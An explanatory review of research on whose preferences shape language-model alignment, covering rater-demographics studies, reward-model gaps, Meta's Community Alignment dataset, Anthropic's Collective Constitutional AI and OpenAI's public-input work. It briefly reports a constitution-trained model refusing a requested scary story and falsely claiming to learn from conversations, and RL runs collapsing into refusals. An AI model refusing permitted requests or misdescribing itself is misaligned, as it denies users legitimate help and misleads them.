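Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, trained separate models on judgments from different groups of raters. The task was content moderation, or deciding which comments a website should delete. They showed raters pairs of comments, often toxic, that were similar except for the group they mentioned, such as women in one and Catholics in the other. Raters said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other, first in their own view and then in the view of the average American. A thousand raters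 judged 20 pairs each, drawn from the 1,500 pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed most.

People's own views varied with education, age and politics. Compared with graduates, raters with only a high school education had 0.79 times the odds of accepting different treatment for the two comments. If 30% of graduates accepted it, about 25% of the high school group would. Men and women gave almost the same answers, and the difference between white and non-white raters was small enough to be due to chance.

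Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the labels, one on each group's labels and one on everybody's. They used BERT, a small language model from Google, so the classifiers are more like reward models than chatbots. For each group, the table shows how well its labels were predicted by the classifier trained on that group and by the best classifier trained on another group. The scores are balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

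| Labels to predict | Classifier trained on the same group | Best classifier trained on another group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0% | 62.7% (men) |
| Men | 59.8% | 60.7% (women) |
| Non-white | 55.6% | 58.4% (white) |
| White | 66.5% | 58.1% (non-white) |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% (38 and over) |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% (under 38) |
| Democrats | 57.7% | 58.0% (Republicans) |
| Independents | 62.2% | 63.9% (Democrats) |
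| Republicans | 58.9% | 58.8% (Democrats) |

On a test set with labels from everyone, classifiers trained on labels from different genders, races or age groups differed significantly in accuracy. But training on a group's own labels usually didn't help predict how that group would label. It gave the best result for only three of the nine groups, and for Republicans the margin was a tenth of a point. Most of the differences in the table are within the margin of error, with race and age the main exceptions.

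Some groups' labels were easier to predict whichever labels the classifier had learned from, perhaps because members of those groups agreed with one another more. The amount of data doesn't fully explain the results, since the older group had about five times as many raters as the younger one, yet the classifier trained on the older group's labels did worse at predicting everyone's labels (56.1% against 62.3%). Lerner and colleagues don't settle on a cause.

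This is also an indirect test of whose preferences a model learns, because Lerner and colleagues trained every classifier on raters' guesses about the average American's views. They had to add an older dataset to get enough training data, and it mostly recorded such guesses. The difference between older and younger raters reversed when they guessed at the average American's views instead of giving their own, so a classifier that predicts older people's guesses may reveal little about what older people want.

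Lerner and colleagues also combined the group classifiers by majority vote, which gives every group the same weight however many raters it has. The combination beat the single classifier trained on all the data for eight of the nine groups. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-white raters and from 63.0% to 68.4% for white raters. The gain may come from combining several classifiers, which usually improves accuracy, rather than from equal weighting. A comparison with classifiers trained on random subsets of raters would distinguish between the two explanations.

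### Do demographics predict ratings?

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens found group differences in more ordinary language tasks. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people, sampled to match the US population on sex, age and race. Some rated how offensive Reddit comments were or how polite emails were. Others rewrote emails to make them more polite or answered questions about a passage.

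Black raters scored the same comments 0.18 points higher than Asian raters did on a five-point scale of offensiveness, while Hispanic raters scored them 0.41 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Men and women did not differ significantly. Raters with a college degree scored emails 0.15 points lower for politeness than those with a high school education. Accuracy on the reading questions also varied with race, age and education, which Pei and Jurgens connect to unequal schooling.

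Pei and Jurgens also compared their raters' scores with those in Ruddit, the earlier dataset that supplied the comments. White raters' average scores correlated at 0.66 with the original scores, against about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, and Pei and Jurgens suggest that Ruddit may largely reflect white people's views. Sample size could also produce this pattern, because white people are the largest group in a representative American sample, so their averages are based on more ratings per comment and contain less noise.

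A similar problem affects the differences between groups. The statistical model allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for each person having supplied about 50 ratings. In a small group, a few people who habitually give high or low scores can make it look as if the whole group does.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) separated individual habits from group tendencies in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict individual raters' scores on five tasks, including POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. Some versions were given only the text, while others were also given the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

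When the training data included other ratings by the same people, demographics improved the model's predictions slightly and the identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identification number did not improve them further. For people who were not in the training data, demographics barely improved predictions over the text alone.

The gains from demographics came mostly from raters with a unique combination of traits, and there was no consistent gain for common profiles. The model had mostly used demographics to recognise individuals. If only one rater is an Asian woman in her early sixties with a graduate degree, for example, that description identifies her as well as an ID number does.

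All the raters were in the US, and the model had no data on their politics or religion. The offensiveness task had only 262 raters, so the model also had few examples of most profiles. Its failure to find a general pattern therefore doesn't prove that none exists. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge a conflicting result from Fleisig and colleagues (2023), whose models predicted ratings better from demographics than from identification numbers.

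*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study of everyday advice, also found little difference between groups. In the study, 550 raters judged 2,262 dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit this to the team. Each dilemma had two options, one of which expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. American and English raters both chose the empathetic option 42% of the time. Women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. The youngest raters chose it somewhat more often, at 47%.

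These averages cover hundreds of dilemmas and could hide disagreement about particular ones. If one group favoured empathy only at work and another only at home, both could average 50%. The raters were also mostly from the US and the UK. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that these groups differ much in their general leanings, but they don't show that the groups would pick the same answer to a given question.

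### Small gaps between groups, large ones within them

These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the tasks differ. Lerner and colleagues deliberately chose comments that divided people, and Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline ones. A rater's background can matter more in such cases. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier research that found the strongest differences when the content concerned the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments. Homan and Taylor (2022), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, found that raters' judgments about the safety of chatbot conversations differed significantly between regions and between annotation platforms, so where a developer recruits raters may matter as well as whom it recruits.

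The size of the differences matters more. The variation in ratings has two parts:

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

Pei and Jurgens found a gap of about 0.2 points between the average scores of Black and Asian raters. If two groups of equal size differ by that much, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point, the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance within them is 1. Group membership then accounts for about 1% of the variation. A researcher with thousands of ratings can detect such a gap, as Pei and Jurgens did, but group membership would be almost no help in predicting one person's score, which Orlikowski and colleagues tried to do.

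A difference between groups that barely helps predict individual choices can still matter in training. Suppose 53% of one group and 47% of another prefer answer X to answer Y. Knowing a rater's group lets you guess their choice correctly only 53% of the time. But RLHF with a weak penalty can amplify a 53% preference to 77% of the model's answers, as in the earlier example of exhausted raters. A model trained on the first group's feedback would then mostly answer X, while one trained on the second group's would mostly answer Y. This calculation assumes ideal training on a single pair of answers, with a starting model that favours neither.

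The number of raters also matters because people within each group vary. If individual raters' tendency to choose X has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average of a random pool of 40 people will typically differ from the population average by about 5 points, nearly as much as the 6-point gap between the two groups. With 1,000 raters, the typical error falls to about 1 point. Balancing the demographics of a small pool leaves most of this error, which fits the poor results of PRISM's smallest panels.

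### Location gaps after preference tuning

A 2024 study by Ryan and colleagues compared language models before and after preference tuning. According to *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the study found that tuning affected performance unequally across users' locations. The comparison rules out differences that existed before tuning as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the raters, the prompts or something else in the tuning was responsible.

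To look for a cause in the reward models, Li and colleagues took pairs of answers that PRISM participants had rated and checked how often each of nine public reward models preferred the same answer as the participant. Agreement differed by 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched locations, depending on the reward model, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine. The gaps between religious groups were larger, at 7.8 to 16.1 points, and those between genders were at most 5.6 points.

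Comparing the best and worst groups exaggerates differences when there are many small groups, as there are for religion. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so lower agreement in one region could mean that people there asked about subjects on which any reward model would do badly.

Li and colleagues suspect that the uneven spread of raters around the world explains the location gaps. This is hard to check because developers rarely document who their raters were. Two of the reward models shared a base model but were trained on different preference data, and their location gaps were 8.1 and 5.1 points. The preference data therefore seem to affect the gap, although the two datasets may differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters.

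To narrow the gaps, Li and colleagues retrained two reward models to give similar scores to answers written from different groups' perspectives. For a model based on Llama, the average gap across nine traits, including location, fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but its score on a standard test of judging chat answers also fell, from 91.6 to 81.8. The gap may have narrowed partly because the model had become worse at telling answers apart. Li and colleagues point out that the method, taken to its limit, would produce a reward model that gives every answer the same score.

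## Community Alignment: raters can only choose among the answers they are shown

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would welcome a reply that speaks to their faith, while others would prefer a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. A developer who wants to serve both groups might sample a few answers from a model and ask people to pick the best. If the model writes only secular answers, religious raters have to pick one of those, and the data won't show that they wanted something else. Recruiting a representative sample of raters wouldn't fix this.

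In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) use this example to introduce a large study at Meta. They compared the variety in people's preferences with the variety in models' answers, then tested whether more varied candidate answers change what a model can learn.

### What people chose and what models wrote

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each national population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for public speaking tips or for a headline about a trip to Miami, and picked a favourite from four short answers to each.

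Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, generated all the answers. One was its default reply. For the other three, Zhang and colleagues prompted Llama for answers with different perspectives on a particular value dimension, then selected by hand one from each end of the dimension and one balanced answer.

Seventy percent of the prompts used one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, while secular-rational values put more weight on reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first and tend to go with distrust of outsiders, while self-expression values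 favour autonomy, diversity and a say in public decisions. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional or survival one, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

In all five countries the scores clustered around the middle, but many people leaned towards each of the four combinations of values. The countries looked much alike. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions do separate countries in the World Values Survey, but that survey has questions about subjects such as God and abortion. Zhang and colleagues suspect that everyday prompts don't bring out the same national differences.

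They then gave the prompts to 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had GPT-4o compare each reply with the balanced answer participants had seen. In English, almost all the models' average scores leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

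Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores, meaning that 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. The figure compares people's average leanings with the models', so it doesn't mean that the other 59% would dislike the models' answers.

The analysis also leaves out every choice of the default reply. Americans picked this reply 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, when chance would give 25%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so one end of the dimension often had two answers and the other only one. But the exclusion also removes the cases in which people liked what a model writes by default. With the default included, scores shifted towards self-expression,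 although a substantial part of each country's sample stayed on the survival side.

Excluding the default choices also makes individual scores noisy. Of the 20 prompts an American saw, about 14 concerned the two dimensions, and typically only five or six of those would remain, or fewer than three per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would often score a quarter of the scale away from the middle. The models' scores average over several times as many prompts, so people vary more than models partly because of how they were scored.

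### Asking for four different answers at once

The answers alone give better evidence that candidates lack variety. Developers usually sample candidates independently, by running a model several times on the same prompt with some randomness in its word choice. Zhang and colleagues generated four answers per prompt this way, about the most that raters usually see. Averaged across models, the four included at least one traditional answer for 15% of prompts and at least one survival answer for 30%.

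If each answer has the same independent chance p of being traditional, then

P(at least one traditional answer among n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a set of four answers includes a traditional one for 15% of prompts, the chance p that any single answer is traditional is about 4%. At that rate, a rater would have to read 23 answers per prompt to find a traditional one for 60% of prompts, and more if some prompts almost never produce one. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because answers can differ in wording and still express the same values.

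Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to appear in it. They do this by prompting the model once to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Because the model writes the answers one after another, it can make each differ from those before it.

One example is the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" When GPT-4o wrote four answers independently, all of them began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four together, one suggested spending just five minutes on the task, and another said that slowing down to talk was valuable in itself. Across models, the share of prompts with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60% when the models wrote the answers together, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%,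 although the instruction mentions neither dimension.

That still leaves 40% of prompts without a traditional answer. The method also depends on what the model treats as "diverse values", so any view the model doesn't connect with the prompt will still be missing.

### Can a model learn a preference from these answers?

For a training experiment, Zhang and colleagues took about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers. The first contained answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote independently, the second contained PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third contained answers that Llama wrote together. Instead of using the ratings from PRISM's participants, they had GPT-4o pick whichever answer best expressed a target value, such as traditional values.

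They used these choices to adapt two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in four ways:

- putting ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt
- training the model to imitate the preferred answers
- direct preference optimisation (DPO) on preferred and rejected answers, after imitation training
- reinforcement learning with GPT-4o's verdicts as the reward, also after imitation training

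GPT-4o then compared each adapted model's answers with those of the original model on prompts not used in training. A win rate of 50% means no movement towards the target value. The table gives the DPO results for the larger model.

| Target value | Independent answers from one model | Independent answers from 21 models | Answers written together by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
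| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the effect on the three training methods as a rise in win rate from near chance to around 70–90%. Most results fit, but win rates for secular-rational values reached only 55–70%, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way. Putting examples in the prompt worked well only for self-expression. Answers written together gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was the smaller model with examples of survival values in its prompt, whose win rate was 43%.

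The reinforcement learning results are harder to compare because Zhang and colleagues set a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model in many of the runs with independent answers, which also holds down the win rate. Without the stronger penalty, those models collapsed into refusals or answered "no" to almost everything. The DPO runs used the same penalty for all three sets of answers and still showed large gains, so the difference in penalties can't explain the whole effect.

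The AI judge, GPT-4o, applied the same standard to every set, so a different mix of raters or rater fatigue can't explain the gaps. Its mistakes matter less here than they would elsewhere, because the aim was to test whether training could capture this judge's preferences, whatever they were.

But the experiment contains no human preferences, so it can't show that religious people would like the "traditional" model. A higher win rate can also come from a more one-sided answer. When asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, the smaller model trained with DPO towards secular-rational values called that a myth, while the version trained on Llama's independent answers gave arguments on both sides. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend deploying models optimised for a single value.

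People's values also differ along more than two dimensions. This matters little for the finding about independent sampling, since missing two of the best-known differences in values is already a serious failure. It matters more for the proposed remedy because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, success on these two dimensions doesn't show that their method would reveal other preferences.

### The released dataset

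They used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the opening message of each conversation, raters chose among three answers that Llama had written together and one default reply. For later messages, Llama wrote all four together. Raters marked only their favourite, so the dataset doesn't show how the other three answers compare.

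The instructions told raters to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's approach with InstructGPT. To find careless raters, Zhang and colleagues included tests in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt. They also audited raters' written explanations and removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed the checks.

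At least ten people judged the same set of answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how their opinions divide. In PRISM, nearly every prompt has only one rater. Zhang and colleagues had Llama write the shared prompts and told it to avoid politics, physical health and mental or emotional health, among other subjects. These limits would probably exclude a message about grief. Raters could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but usually only one person judged the answers to those.

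The full pool of raters was younger and more male than intended, especially in India, where 69% were men. Zhang and colleagues therefore recruited again from under-represented groups. They also selected subsets, totalling 2,215 people, whose make-up is close to target figures for age, gender and ethnicity. They call these subsets "balanced" rather than "representative", although Kirk and colleagues used "representative" for PRISM samples matched on the same three traits. The age and gender targets describe users of generative AI, a narrower group than the public.

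Matching on three traits leaves large gaps on others. In the balanced American subset, 77% had completed a degree or other post-secondary education, and 34% described themselves as left-leaning, compared with 15% as right-leaning. Practical obstacles contributed to these gaps. Many raters over 55 needed help by video call to use the software, and everyone needed some English because the instructions were in English and auditors read the explanations in it. The nationally representative survey is therefore better evidence of how common a preference is, while the dataset has more judgments per person and a wider choice of answers.

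### Models trained on the dataset

Later work suggests that a model may not learn a group's preferences even when the group is included among the raters. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, trained a small Llama model on the English part of the dataset. They measured how much more probable the trained model made the answers raters picked than those they rejected. This margin tended to be below average for education groups that supplied few comparisons. The test used only 425 comparisons, so the figures for the smallest groups are unreliable.

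In a larger experiment, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (*What do Reward Models Memorize?*, 2026) also found a gap by education. They trained reward models on 25 overlapping samples from the balanced English subset and compared predictions for the same raters with and without those raters' judgments in the training data. The models were much worse at predicting the judgments of raters with at most a secondary education when those judgments were left out of training. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or choice of topics to explain this. Nearly all of these raters had joined in the second round of recruitment, so the cause could be something else about that round.

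Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) object in *PLURAL* that Community Alignment covers too few non-Western countries and records preferences between generic answers, which may reveal little about the values behind those preferences. They start instead from a nationally representative values survey. They use language models to turn each respondent's survey answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the respondent's views and one that contrasts with them.

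They trained separate models for individual countries and compared them with national profiles from GLOBE, a study of middle managers' values. Training on Community Alignment brought a model moderately closer to India's profile but not to Brazil's, while training on PLURAL brought models closer to both. Evaluators in each country then chose which reply was more typical of national values. They picked the PLURAL model's reply over the Community Alignment model's 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. Only the Indian result was statistically significant.

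These tests give a model a higher score the closer it is to a national average. Zhang and colleagues found that preferences for everyday answers varied within countries but hardly at all between them, so a model could learn a lot from their dataset without moving closer to any national average.

PLURAL also shows that training can lose variety even when the candidate answers differ by design. Agarwal and colleagues found that their country-specific models kept only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles after DPO, compared with 30% after training to imitate the preferred answers.

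## Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI: samples that write or test the rules

The raters described so far judged answers, and a training algorithm inferred what they wanted. A developer can also ask people directly which rules a model should follow. People can then ask for a kind of answer that no model has written yet, which they can't do by comparing existing answers. But people who agree on a rule may disagree about what it requires in a particular case, and someone still has to turn their words into training data.

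### A constitution written by a thousand Americans

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, a method in which a model does part of the raters' work by applying written principles. A model writes two answers to a prompt, and a model then picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." These picks serve as preference comparisons in training. Anthropic's staff wrote the original list of principles, called the constitution.

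In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced the staff's list with one from the public. The study was a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with ways for the public to shape AI. A survey company supplied 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and region. Its tools did not allow matching on race.

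Participants had to have read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month. Pilot studies without this filter had attracted more spam. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not skew the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product never discuss it with friends or family, so the filter probably excluded far more than the other 42%.

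Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements from other participants. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 votes per person.

Huang and colleagues did not simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement then received a score for "group-aware consensus":

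consensus = P(agree, in group A) × P(agree, in group B)

If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 79% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The cutoff was 0.723, which a statement reaches when about 85% of each group agrees.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula largely prevents this, since either group could block a statement that the other liked. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. If 5% of each group objects strongly to a statement and everyone else agrees with it, the statement still scores 0.90.

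The formula also filters out contested subjects. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both failed, so the public constitution contains no principle on the question. Participants could also vote on statements about giving priority to marginalised communities and protecting free speech, but the constitution contains nothing on either. According to Coyne, a representative group's authority would be most useful in persistent disagreements like these.

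### What the researchers still decided

Between the votes and the finished constitution, Huang and colleagues made several decisions of their own:

- They supplied 21 statements to show participants what was wanted, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. They thought these were unlikely to have affected the result much, but at least nine of the 21 reappear in the public constitution in nearly the same words. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's list.
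- They removed duplicates and statements they judged nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. "The AI should report illegal activity" went because the model had no means of reporting anything.
- They set the cutoff so that the public list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they expected training to work more reliably on a similar list.
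- They merged similar statements so that no idea would count twice. Ten statements about bias, balance and facts became four principles. Anthropic's own constitution repeats itself freely and uses the word "harmless" six times.
- They reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between two answers.
- They trained on Anthropic's existing set of harmful prompts, and left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

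Huang and colleagues tried to limit their influence by having two or three people do the splitting and merging independently. They also published the votes, so others can test different choices.

### One model for each constitution

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the public's list of 75 principles and Anthropic's list of 58, and estimates that about half of their concepts overlap. The public list emphasises objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's does, and it more often describes good behaviour than bad. Anthropic's list has four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less wealthy societies. The public list has none, although one of the 21 starting statements was about respecting non-Western perspectives. Anthropic's list also has more than a dozen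 principles on an AI's desires, power or risk to humanity, while the public list has only a few.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same, including the original training data, the human feedback on helpfulness, the prompts, the settings and the random seeds. Unlike the earlier studies of OpenAI's models, this experiment compares two trained models that differ only in their constitutions. But the constitutions differ in length, repetition and phrasing as well as in who wrote them. Training a third model on principles that staff had written in the style of the public list would show how much of the effect comes from asking the public.

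The two models were almost equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 85.6% on school mathematics problems, while the other model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. Paid raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harm, the models' scores differed by 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which means raters would choose one model over the other about 53% of the time. This score is described as harmlessness in the study's text but labeled harmfulness in its table, so it is unclear which model did better.

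The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ test asks questions about people from different groups without giving enough information to answer them, and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, with an especially large gap for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the accessibility principle may explain the disability result. The principles about sticking to facts could also have helped in every category, because the right answer to these questions is that there isn't enough information to tell.

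On the OpinionQA polling questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 points further from those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often refused to give an opinion. Consulting a sample of Americans therefore made the model less like Americans on this measure. The participants may have wanted this, since they had asked for impartiality.

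The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the other said it had no view. Some principles produced odd results. The public list includes "Choose the response that is least scary", and the public model refused to tell a scary story when asked for one. The list also includes a principle about learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied, "The more data I'm exposed to, the smarter I become!" The other model correctly said that it did not learn from its conversations. People who agree that an AI should learn from its mistakes presumably don't want it to claim falsely that it does.

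These examples show that a principle can affect behaviour, but not how often it does. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated to what extent a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

### OpenAI compares its rules with people's choices

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes how the company began by funding ten outside teams, picked from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways for the public to set rules for AI. One team, Collective Dialogues, looked for policies that people across the political spectrum could support. All the guidelines it developed with American participants, including some on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. But in every session, a few people thought it was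 always wrong to stop an AI from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

OpenAI then formed a team to collect public input itself. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports how well that document matched the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US.

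Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and explained the rankings. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had a model write three of the answers to reflect different opinions about the best reply, so participants could choose between real alternatives, as in Community Alignment. GPT-4o wrote the fourth answer.

OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

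An 80% match is surprisingly high for prompts that OpenAI picked because people might disagree about them. InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The answers in the new study may have been easier to tell apart. GPT-5 Thinking had also learned from human preferences in training, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how it read the rules. Some of the match may therefore come from the model's ability to predict what people like, which it would have even without the Model Spec. Having the model rank the answers again without the document would show how much of the match the Model Spec accounts for.

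OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants' choices. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading the responses, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher caught subtler points, for example that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. Neither method included asking participants whether they agreed with the final proposals.

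### What OpenAI adopted and declined

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguishes clarifications, which fit its existing principles, from changes to the principles themselves, and it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, reproduces one of the adopted changes, a clarification of the rule on political content. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. The new wording allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, regardless of the topic, politician or party.

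OpenAI did not adopt two proposals with considerable support. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company declined because of the risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its existing intentions but needed more research and product work first. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account and points out that the company kept the final decision.

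OpenAI has a reasonable defence of its veto. Someone who ranks four replies to one request for a campaign message can't judge from them what would happen if a campaign sent a million messages, each written for a different voter. Safety staff can take such effects into account. But this also means that OpenAI never asked participants about the effects that decided the matter. It could have explained the risk to them and asked again, and it says that consequential changes need more deliberation. The company has kept its position on targeting, and its *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit individualised or segmented campaign messages even if a person reviews them before they go out.

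The veto matters more if public input is meant to make the rules legitimate, which OpenAI names as a key goal, than if it only gives the company evidence. This is because the participants had no authority in Coyne's sense unless OpenAI agreed to be bound by their input. Huang and colleagues came closer to binding themselves when they told participants that the winning rules would directly instruct a chatbot, and then trained one on them. OpenAI changed the text of a document in its study but did not measure any effect on a trained model.

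### CoVal: criteria written by participants

A ranking shows which answer someone prefers but not why. OpenAI's participants had also judged what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published these judgments as a dataset. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained.

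The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted an explanation of the Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps at most four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

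In the full version, an answer earns points for every criterion it meets:

points = average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^(1/4)

The total is then divided by the highest achievable score. Because of the exponent, the number of raters has little effect, and a criterion rated by 17 people gets a multiplier of only about 2. Participants never saw one another's criteria, so each criterion a participant wrote has only its author's rating. One person who writes a criterion and rates it 10 therefore has about as much influence as 17 people who rate another criterion 5 on average.

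To test whether the scores predict what people like, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. For 140 of the prompts, these people ranked three answers: the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be more helpful and clear in general. People preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The scores matched the average ranking of everyone who judged a prompt on about 75% of pairs. This figure is higher because averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between individuals. CoVal-core, which drops the minority criteria, did as well as the full version. But this test gives little weight to a minority's objections, because it measures agreement with individual choices and average rankings.

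The full criteria matched participants' preferences on only 61% of the answer pairs from the original study, while GPT-5 Thinking matched people about 80% of the time on the same kind of material. The two figures may reflect different ways of counting agreement, but the gap is further reason to suspect that the model's general ability to predict what people like accounts for part of its success.

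Hitzig and colleagues also scored five versions of GPT-5. All scored well above 50%, the thinking versions did better than the chat versions, and a version that more often complies with harmful requests came last. Readers can look up the reasons for a CoVal score and dispute them. In one example, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs are. The core criteria require both a neutral tone without personal opinions and an affirmation that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would consider these requirements incompatible. The chat version received credit for the affirmation, although its reply left a blank for the family's own belief.

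### Small samples, online panels and changing opinions

A thousand people are enough for a national poll, but these studies divided their samples into smaller parts. If participants in the Anthropic study had spread their votes evenly over the 275 remaining statements, each statement would have received about 139 votes, around 49 of them from the smaller group. For a statement that 85% of each group supports, chance alone would then typically move the consensus score by about 0.05 in either direction. The median score was 0.70, close to the cutoff of 0.723, so chance probably determined whether many statements met the cutoff. This affected the constitution less than it might have because so many statements repeated an idea. Losing one of a dozen statements about honesty, for example, would hardly change it.

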